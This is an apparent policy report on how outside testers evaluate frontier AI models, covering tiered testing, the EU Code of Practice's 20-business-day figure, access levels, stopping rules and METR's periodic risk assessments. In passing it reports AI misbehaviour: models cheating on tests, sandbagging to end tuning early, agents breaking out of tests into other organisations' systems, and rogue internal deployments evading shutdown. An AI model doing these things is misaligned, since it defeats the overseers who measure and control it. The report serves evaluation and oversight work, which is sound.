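UK AISI's suites use a language model to grade answers to open questions against a list of points written by experts, and the institute calibrates this grader against scores from human experts. Inspect's standard scorers for such questions, however, use the model under test as the grader unless the tester names another. A team in a hurry could leave this default in place and have each new model grade its own answers, so a higher score might reflect a more generous grader rather than better answers.

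Testers can also prepare to detect cheating by the model. An add-on called Scout searches finished transcripts for signs of cheating, and Hawk can run Scout over all the attempts in a test. Staff still have to judge the flagged transcripts, as METR's staff did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A scanner written for known tricks may miss new ones, so testers also need to read a sample of the runs it didn't flag.

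### When the light tier misses something

Later tiers can only catch models that the first tier flags. If the light tier flags 70% of the models that deserve a closer look, and the deeper tests correctly identify 90% of those, the institute will catch 63% overall. Perfect deeper tests would raise that only to 70%.

In 2024, UK AISI rated the accuracy of its light tier of testing as low and warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It did not yet know how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher one, which it called a key open question, and it noted that false negatives could make the substitution unreliable. It had also found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

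The trigger for the second tier is an increase over the best earlier model, so a light test can still show that a new model is better even if it badly understates what every model can do. The institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models somewhat supports this, since a small token budget led to the same closest matches as a large one.

On the 32-step cyber range, a light test with a small token budget that counted only completed runs would have shown no difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. UK AISI had suggested in its plan that tests give credit for partial solutions, so that they still measure progress on tasks too hard to complete. A trigger based on the gain over the previous model can also miss a slow rise. If UK AISI looked closer only after a gain of ten points, five successive models could each gain six points without prompting a closer look, although the last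 would be 30 points above the starting level.

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends starting with light tests when resources are short, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA advises testers to decide first which results would change the next step, and to state the limitations in their reports. Testers who follow this advice still need to know how often their light tests miss something.

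Automated suites can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. METR had estimated a 50% success rate on tasks of more than five hours for Opus 4.5, released almost a year earlier. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the two sets of tasks differ and OpenAI's success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because a program can mark only tasks with a checkable answer, and developers can most easily train their models on those same tasks.

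A light-tier score that is too high leads to an unnecessary deeper test, while one that is too low lets a model skip a deeper test it needed. UK AISI could estimate how often the light tier misses such models by running its standard tier on some of the models the light tier had cleared. If it tested ten and found nothing concerning, the 95% upper bound on the share of cleared models that should have been flagged would still be about 26%. By the institute's estimate, those tests would take 10 to 20 weeks, but it could run them on versions already on sale, without developers' permission.

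## The EU Code of Practice and its 20 business days

The developer usually decides how long outside testers have a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, including a duty to evaluate those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted, gives a figure of 20 business days for testers' time with a model. In a note on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

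### What developers commit to provide

Appendix 3.4 of the chapter lists what a team that evaluates a model should receive.

| Resource | What the team should receive |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results |
| Computing power | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns |
| Staff | Adequate numbers, with technical skill and knowledge of the risk |
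| Engineering | Budget and support, including for finding and fixing bugs or refusals that lower the score |
| Model access | The version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the chain of thought, activations and gradients |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms from the developer's own team to independent outside evaluators, so METR or Apollo should get adequate time and computing power on the same basis as OpenAI's staff. The only difference is that the developer may rely on the outside group's assurance that it has enough people.

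The engineering item largely overlaps with METR's spurious failures. Time is the only resource for which the Code gives a figure. It sets no token budget, and UK AISI's budgets alone have ranged from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a developer and a tester could easily disagree about what is adequate.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, narrows that disagreement. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to limit both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example by fine-tuning it or by adapting computing power, rate limits and scaffolds. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage, and the model must have at least the tools it will have in normal use. An attacker with $85 can pay for a full run on UK AISI's 32-step range, so a cap that stops every attempt long before the end would be hard to defend. The Future of Life Institute's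 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' published reports with this appendix. It credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with reporting some weapons-related test results as success within five attempts.

These rules apply to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before putting a model on the market and repeat before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the earlier assessment. They do not apply to the lighter automated tests that developers can run throughout a model's life.

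### A requirement or an example?

Summaries of the Code differ on whether the 20 business days are compulsory, and Charnock and colleagues describe them both ways. They write in one paragraph that the Code treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations, and in another that it requires developers to provide it.

The wording supports the weaker reading, in which 20 business days is an example of adequate time. Developers commit to giving teams enough time to do the work competently, "as appropriate" for the risk and for the method and its novelty. A separate sentence, beginning "For example", describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

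The 20-day figure still has some force, because a developer that allows only five days needs a reason why five are enough. Under the text, that reason must be based on the risk, the method and how new the method is. Rerunning an established automated suite could be a good reason, but a launch date could not, because it isn't one of those factors. The words "at least" also mean that a new method for a serious risk may need more than 20 days.

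The Code does not specify when the 20 business days begin. They cover designing the tests as well as running them, and a tester can do much of the design before the model arrives. On a literal reading, a team could spend one week preparing and three weeks with the model. Charnock and colleagues interpret the figure as 20 business days of access to the model, which is the safer reading for testers because debugging and analysis depend on the model or its output. On the schedule sketched earlier, that much access would allow 17 rounds of tuning.

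### When a developer can skip outside testing

A developer may leave out outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one that has already passed a full assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

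- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- Its scores on lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

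A new flagship will usually fail the benchmark condition because it scores higher than its predecessor, so the exemption suits smaller or cheaper models. But it depends on lightweight tests that can miss a real gain. For example, testing with a small token budget would have missed Claude Mythos Preview's gain on UK AISI's 32-step range. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement error.

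A developer may also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, a figure separate from the one for the length of a test. A developer that finds no one must count the lack of outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What signing does

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had signed by 1 August 2025, while Meta declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

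A company that signs the Code can cite it to show that it complies with the AI Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But according to the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The 20 days illustrate a commitment in a voluntary code, which is one way to meet a legal duty. If a signatory gave an outside tester only five days, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. It would have to argue that the evaluation as a whole fell short of the Act's requirements, with the short window as part of its evidence.

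### The case for the figure

The Code gives no calculation for the 20 business days, but the figure is consistent with testers' estimates. METR assumed in its 2024 protocol that a small, experienced team would need about a month. UK AISI's light and standard tiers take four weeks in total if run one after the other at their longest estimates.

Charnock and colleagues expect a longer window to give testers time to build new tests, repeat failed ones, and sample repeatedly, which makes the results statistically firmer. They also expect it to give governments and the public more reason to trust a developer's claims. Their argument depends on the same number of people working on the test throughout, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. A group that tests several models at once would gain less.

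Attackers may have more than 20 business days, which is another reason not to go lower. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a typical non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The definition does not apply to people who misuse a released model, but it suggests how much effort the drafters thought realistic. Ten testers with 20 business days would have less than a third of the time of ten attackers with three months.

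Long attempts need calendar time too. Four weeks would leave room to repair a fault in a week-long, billion-token attempt and start again.

More days would not have solved every problem that testers reported, though. METR also lacked access to o3's reasoning and had too few long tasks. The Code's Appendix 3.4 covers more than the 20 days, and its provisions on access and information address the lack of access to reasoning.

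### The objection that it delays releases

UK AISI received Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025. If Anthropic had then waited for 20 business days of testing, the test would have ended on 10 December and the launch would have slipped by at least 17 days. Longer tests also take up developers' staff time, and a company could respond by launching outside the EU first, which would leave European users waiting.

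A developer can avoid the delay by handing over a checkpoint earlier. Anthropic could have kept its launch date by giving UK AISI a model on 27 October. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5, giving METR its first checkpoint exactly 20 business days before the release, though METR had only 17 of them before its interim report. A developer that wants both a full test and time to respond to it has to start even earlier.

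Giving testers 20 business days without delaying a launch requires a suitable checkpoint a month beforehand, and a developer that finishes training late may not have one. It would then have to delay the release or justify a shorter test. Charnock and colleagues propose ways to save staff time, such as using standard protocols to reduce negotiation and having one employee handle the testers' questions. The Code also lets a developer acting in good faith send its full report to the regulator up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once. This reduces the paperwork before a launch but does not shorten the testing.

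### The objection that the model changes

A developer may keep training a model during the month before release, so the testers may describe a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues list this among the main drawbacks of long windows. The second checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored higher in UK AISI's tests, which suggests that the concern is real.

But the checkpoint can change during a short window too, as it did during METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If testing starts earlier, the team can use the first checkpoint as a proxy for the final one and compare the two in the last few days.

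The Code does not specify how many of the 20 days testers should have with the final version. A team could spend 19 days on an early checkpoint and one on the final version. If the last comparison showed a large difference between the two, the team would have no time left to explain it. The developer would have to rely on its safety margin, which the Code says must allow for under-elicitation and later gains in ability. Reserving the last week for the final version would answer the objection better than shortening the whole test.

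### Have developers met it?

For each model discussed earlier that has a published access window, the table gives the longest access, in business days, that the developer or a tester has made public for any outside group.

| Model | Longest published access | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks | More than 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, at most five | 15 to 25 |
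| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July to 1 August 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo, from 24 January 2026 until launch at the latest | At most 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than a month, for companies testing jailbreaks | At least 23 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Among later models, GPT-5.6 Sol is the most likely to have met the 20-business-day figure, but part of that month may have fallen after its first release. There are no published dates for the work of the five groups that tested it for dangerous abilities or deception.

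A company that gave testers fewer than 20 business days may still have kept its commitment, since it may have had a good reason or the testers may have prepared in advance. The 20-day figure also applies to developers' own teams, which the table leaves out.

Under the Code, a developer must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model. The report must describe the access and other resources that the internal team and the outside evaluators received, although the outside evaluators may send their part directly to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, which does not have to include this information.

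The AI Office began asking companies about outside testing within a month of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects of the office's first formal requests for information. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission did not name the companies. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such guidance could make the Code's example a firmer expectation.

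### The Commission's own tests

The Commission no longer has to rely on what companies report. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes its new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Article 92*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can evaluate a model when the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a company that refuses access.

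The Commission published draft rules for these tests on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand:

- access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it
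- any level of access that the company's own employees have
- a minimum speed and throughput, which would rule out daily token caps that slow a test down
- an end to any logging that would let the company track the test

METR and Apollo have never reported access as deep as this. The rules require the Commission to set a deadline for a company to give access to its model, but they set no minimum length for the test. Uuk (2026) pointed out this gap in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* and asked for test periods that fit the model's complexity and risk, which the Commission could extend. The final text includes some of his other suggestions, such as declarations of interest by the appointed experts, but nothing on duration.

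The lack of a minimum testing period matters less for the Commission than it would for METR. A minimum mainly protects testers from developers rushing to release a model, but the Commission sets the terms of its own tests and can test a model that is already on sale for as long as it needs. The lack of a minimum would matter most if the Commission tried to finish a test before a launch.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Stan nevertheless describes the power as covering evaluation before release, and the adopted rules let the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it sees signs of an infringement.

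In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about external evaluation and about incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. When Hardwareluxx published *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report on the inquiry, the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach.

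On the official's reading, the Commission's strongest powers begin when a model goes on sale or escapes. The time outside testers get before an ordinary launch still depends on the developer and, if it has signed the Code, on how it interprets the word "appropriate".

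## Other proposals for minimum testing conditions

Testers, researchers and developers have also described what outside testing needs. Most of their proposals, unlike the Code, give no test length. Charnock and colleagues give a number of days, taken from the Code. The others mostly describe what a tester should be able to see, or what the tester should do before stopping.

### What testers should have access to

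In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

AEF-1's access rule, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, testers should also get the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. AEF-1 recommends fine-tuning access if users will be able to fine-tune the model. OpenAI told critics in April 2025 that no standard required fine-tuning, and this recommendation partly closes that gap.

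A rule that sets no number can fit any test, from a set of exam questions that needs little more than an API key to a search for hidden goals that may need the model's internal activations. But a developer and a tester can disagree about what is "sufficient", and outsiders often can't tell who is right. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects and had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret.

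Testers can also adopt AEF-1 as their own standard. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1 and adds its own rules. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something because it is dangerous or confidential, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Such rules protect the public only if enough testers insist on them, because otherwise a developer can hire a tester that doesn't.

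In a more specific proposal, Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels and match them to the Code's three standards for "appropriate" practice, which run from best practice through the state of the art to more innovative methods.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the test |
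| Model | Black-box access to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with the chain of thought and switchable filters | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about the developer's own tests | AL1 plus detailed test methods and tool settings | AL2 plus the contents of datasets, full test reports and transcripts |
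| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time, although Charnock and colleagues note that testers usually need longer to make use of deeper access. They believe that no frontier company has given outsiders more than 20 business days, but xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave more than five weeks for Grok 4, which suggests otherwise. The levels don't specify numbers of tokens or staff. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could provide AL2 now, but they found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

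Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The levels rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
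- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them rely less on the company's statements, and covers more of the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The executive summary calls for access in proportion to the audit's scope. This access can include model internals, governance records and staff interviews. The summary gives no days, tokens or staff numbers for any level.

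These three proposals are less independent than they look. At least four people who worked on AEF-1, including its lead author, Conrad Stosz, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did two of Charnock's four co-authors.

### What testers should do

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines set a minimum for the tester's work. Before the tuning described earlier, the model should have at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, as well as the best available scaffold. If it is noticeably worse than earlier models at basic skills, such as using the right command format, the tester has more work to do. The guidelines also specify which failures the tester should fix before stopping, but they don't set a number of days, tokens or staff.

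*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It covers tests that a program or language model can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It does not cover agentic tests, attacks on safeguards or studies of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of what METR, UK AISI and Apollo do before a launch.

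The network does give numbers for dividing up the test questions. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a suite of 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for the score. A result of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 13 to 15 points, compared with 7 points if the tester could score all 200. The network adds that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

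The network recommends choosing the number of questions by a statistical calculation weighed against cost. It also advises testers to start with small runs and compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which steps a tester with few resources should put first. UK AISI's account of a network discussion also lists the question of what to prioritize when money, people and time are limited, including in elicitation.

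*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes members' current practices and states that it isn't prescribing standards. According to the document, developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The forum acknowledges that replicating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and it lists computing resources for testers among the matters that still need work.

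| Proposal | Time | Computing power and staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No figure in the access rule | No figure in the access rule | Sufficient for the property under test |
| Charnock and colleagues | At least 20 business days | No figures | Three levels |
| Brundage and colleagues | No figure in the summary | No figures in the summary | Four levels, by how much the auditor must trust |
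| METR's guidelines | Until the tester has handled the main failures | No figures | Fine-tuning and the best available scaffold |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer decides | No figures | The minimum information necessary |
| Institute network | No figure | A statistical calculation for the number of questions | Depends on the purpose of the test |

### Fixed inputs and stopping rules

A minimum can specify the inputs to a test, such as days, tokens or staff, or it can set a stopping rule, under which testers continue until more effort no longer raises the scores.

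Fixed inputs are easier to check. A log of dates like the one METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows whether a tester had 20 days, and a developer can plan a launch around that period. But a developer can meet a fixed minimum and still prevent a useful test. If it grants 20 business days but caps usage at 20 million tokens a day, the tester has 400 million tokens, enough for four attempts at UK AISI's 32-step cyber range with the institute's usual budget. A model that finishes the range 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, would fail all four attempts about 24% of the time.

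Testers can also spend too little time on a model. An analyst who splits 20 working days equally among three models spends about seven on each, while five people working on one model for a week put in 25 person-days. Fixed numbers also go out of date. UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens was reasonable for most models until late 2025, but then badly understated what newer models could do.

A stopping rule adapts to the model, but it can end a test too early. If a team tunes an agent on 40 development tasks and stops as soon as a change adds fewer than two solved tasks, one weak change would end the tuning even if later changes would have added more.

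| Run | Change since the previous run | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| 2 | The scaffold no longer cuts off long commands | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| 3 | Clearer descriptions of the tools | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| 4 | The agent must check its answer before submitting | 24 of 40 | 60% |

The rule ends the tuning after run 3, so the team never does the fourth run and reports a score about 12 points too low. A team in a hurry could exploit this by trying the least promising change first. If the team here had started with the tool descriptions, it might have stopped after one change.

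Chance can also trigger the rule. If a change raises the true success rate from 45% to 55%, the team will still see a gain of fewer than two tasks about 29% of the time, assuming every task is equally hard. Requiring two flat results in a row would cut that risk to 8% or less if each change brought a real gain of that size, but would take at least three development runs, or six working days on the schedule sketched earlier.

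A model that deliberately underperforms would satisfy the stopping rule almost at once, because its score would stay flat whatever the team did. A test may also never end. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a stopping rule for tokens would have required a larger budget of unspecified size.

METR's rule depends on why the agent failed, so it avoids the mistake shown in the table. A tester who read the transcripts after run 3 would see that the agent submitted answers without checking them and left most of its budget unused. METR counts this as a spurious failure, so the tester would have to fix it even though the previous change had hardly helped.

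Testers can game this rule by how they sort failures. METR lets a team stop once it has dealt with the five biggest causes and sees new ones appearing. Suppose 30 of 50 failed runs come from poor choices of tool, which METR treats as a trade-off, and the other 20 each have a different cause. A team that counts the tool problem as one cause has to work on all 30 runs. A team that splits it into ten causes of three runs each can deal with five of them and stop with 15 of the 30 runs untouched.

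METR has several checks against such tricks. A third party can read the transcripts to confirm that every failure has an explanation and that the team was allowed to leave it unfixed. If the score drops after the team reruns or excludes some attempts, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Testers should also try their whole procedure on a model whose abilities they know, or on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The team must also vouch for its safety margin in its closing declaration, and ideally another team later tries to beat the score. These checks need time and a willing third party, and a developer under launch pressure may not provide either.

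The two approaches can support each other. A minimum number of days and tokens would guarantee testers enough time and compute, and a list of unrepaired failures would show whether they had used them well. Testers could publish both with the score. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, takes a similar view in its plan for a working group on biological tests. It treats a result as a description of a specified system under a specified procedure, which includes the tester's access and resources. A reader who sees that a score came from three days of testing without tuning can discount it, even if no rule forbids such a test.

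### Four verdicts on Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, CAISI had a week, and Apollo had at most eight weekdays. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Four of the proposals lead to different judgements of UK AISI's and Apollo's tests.

| Proposal | UK AISI | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Access levels | Below AL1 | Below AL1 |
| METR's guidelines | Probably incomplete | Incomplete, and Apollo was right not to vouch for a result |
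| AEF-1 | Depends on the claim | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | No breach | No breach, but little useful signal |

Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels in a paper dated 21 January, three days before Apollo received its first checkpoint. Even AL1, the level they suggest for minor updates, requires at least 20 business days, and the three testers' windows add up to at most 16. The testing would have fallen short of that minimum even with deeper access or a better scaffold.

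Whether a test meets METR's guidelines depends on what was still going wrong at the end. On the schedule used here, UK AISI had no time for a tuning round, so it could have met them only if its existing scaffold had worked on Opus 4.6 without spurious failures, which two days of reading transcripts might have shown. METR wrote its guidelines for tests of ability, and Apollo tests behaviour, but the closing declaration that nothing more was worth trying applies to both. Apollo could not have made that declaration, because it knew of further experiments that might have changed its findings.

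Under AEF-1's access rule, whether a tester had enough access depends on what it claims to have measured. Three days could be enough to compare Opus 4.6 with its predecessor but not to set an upper bound on what Opus 4.6 can do. Apollo's case is harder to judge because "technical access" does not obviously include time. Apollo could query the model and see it remarking on the tests, but it mainly lacked the time to design better ones.

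The Frontier Model Forum's report lets the developer choose when and how deeply outsiders test, so a three-day window does not violate its guidance. The report supports only the objection that Apollo's test yielded little evidence about the model's alignment.

A longer window would have changed only some of these verdicts. If Apollo had received Opus 4.6 for 20 business days, with the information and access AL1 specifies, and had still failed to write a scenario that the model treated as real, the test would have met AL1, but Apollo could not have vouched for the result.

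### State law

As far as the published record shows, Anthropic broke no legal minimum by giving UK AISI three days for testing. The closest American state law to such a minimum is Illinois's SB 315, which AVERI endorsed as a bill and the governor has signed. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a review by an academic research group, discusses the law in the context of auditors' access to non-public information becoming a legal obligation.

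It is not clear that SB 315 or any other state law sets a minimum number of days, tokens or staff. A right of access alone does not guarantee enough time, since an auditor legally entitled to a model's internal records could still receive them three days before a report is due.

### Developers' case against fixed minimums

The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to match each assessment to the model, its use, its risk and the tester's qualifications. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, checking selected results may be enough. The forum also notes that few outside groups can do this work rigorously and securely. A team that spent 20 business days on each model, one at a time, could test about 12 a year. Anthropic alone released three models in 129 days. A minimum that applied to every release would therefore take up scarce testers' time with minor updates. The access levels have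 this problem too, because they set the same 20 days for a minor update as for a large jump in ability.

Security is the forum's other main concern. It wants outsiders to prove they can handle privileged access before they receive it, and companies to share no more than necessary. Charnock and colleagues list ways in which access could go wrong:

- Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.
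- A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack.
- Testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

These risks are good reasons for caution about AL3. They are weaker reasons against a longer testing window, because most of them depend much more on what the tester can see than on whether the tester has one week or four. Testers also have secrets to protect, since the developer's servers normally process their private tasks. MINT quotes three Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement that prevents Google from seeing an evaluator's prompts.

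The staff time required is a stronger objection to a longer testing window. Company employees have to build the safeguards for deeper access and supervise the testers, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the few with the right experience may be busy. Some of this work is done before the test, so it does not increase with each extra day.

The remaining objection concerns release schedules, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the testing needed just before a launch. Auditors would cover things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in periodic deep assessments, and would carry out further reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Each conclusion would list its assumptions and expire when one of them stopped being true. Testers would then need the days before a launch mainly to examine what is new in the model.

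## METR's risk assessments on a schedule separate from launches

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot exercise. It examined how each company was using AI internally at the time, rather than one model due for release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were about to launch.

### The pilot of February and March 2026

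According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Excluding the US public holiday on the first day, that is 20 working days, which matches the figure in the EU's Code of Practice. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

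METR's summary of the pilot gives no staff numbers or token budget, so the window of 20 working days is hard to compare with a launch test. Split evenly among the four companies, it allows five days for each, about as long as CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. If four teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 20 days. Some of the work also served all four assessments. METR used four of its own benchmarks, two by others, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure.

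METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

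METR said the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. Some of the evidence could not have come from querying the models. The companies told METR about incidents they had not made public, and said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

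After the window closed, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. METR published the report on 19 May, the date listed in its *Featured Research*, 64 days after the window closed.

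METR considered the lack of a company veto a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

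### Mythos Preview and the edge of the suite

In March 2026, METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a limited window. It estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The suite had few tasks that long, even after it was enlarged in January.

The curve that METR fits to its results explains why a suite can't give a reliable figure beyond its longest tasks. Suppose a suite contains one-hour tasks, of which a model solves 90%, and ten 16-hour tasks, but nothing longer. With the formula given for GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depends on how many of the ten long tasks the model solves:

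| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 8 of 10 | about 1,800 hours |

If the model solves three more tasks, the estimate rises from two working days to most of a working year. Estimates above 16 hours exceed the length of the longest task, so for those the tester can defend only a lower bound.

A longer testing window would have given METR staff more time to fix the scaffold, which might have raised the lower bound for Mythos Preview. But a reliable estimate required longer tasks, which METR added in November. Kinniment and colleagues used the new suite on public models, which METR can test without waiting for early access from a developer.

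Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so a rule that required outside testing only before a public release would not have covered it, even though Anthropic and some outside organisations were using it.

### The argument for a separate schedule

METR's January 2025 post "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment" had already argued that testing before deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. If an agent can sabotage research or copy itself, the danger begins when staff first give it work, which may be months before any customer sees it. METR made a similar point about GPT-5, saying its own test had come too late to be most useful.

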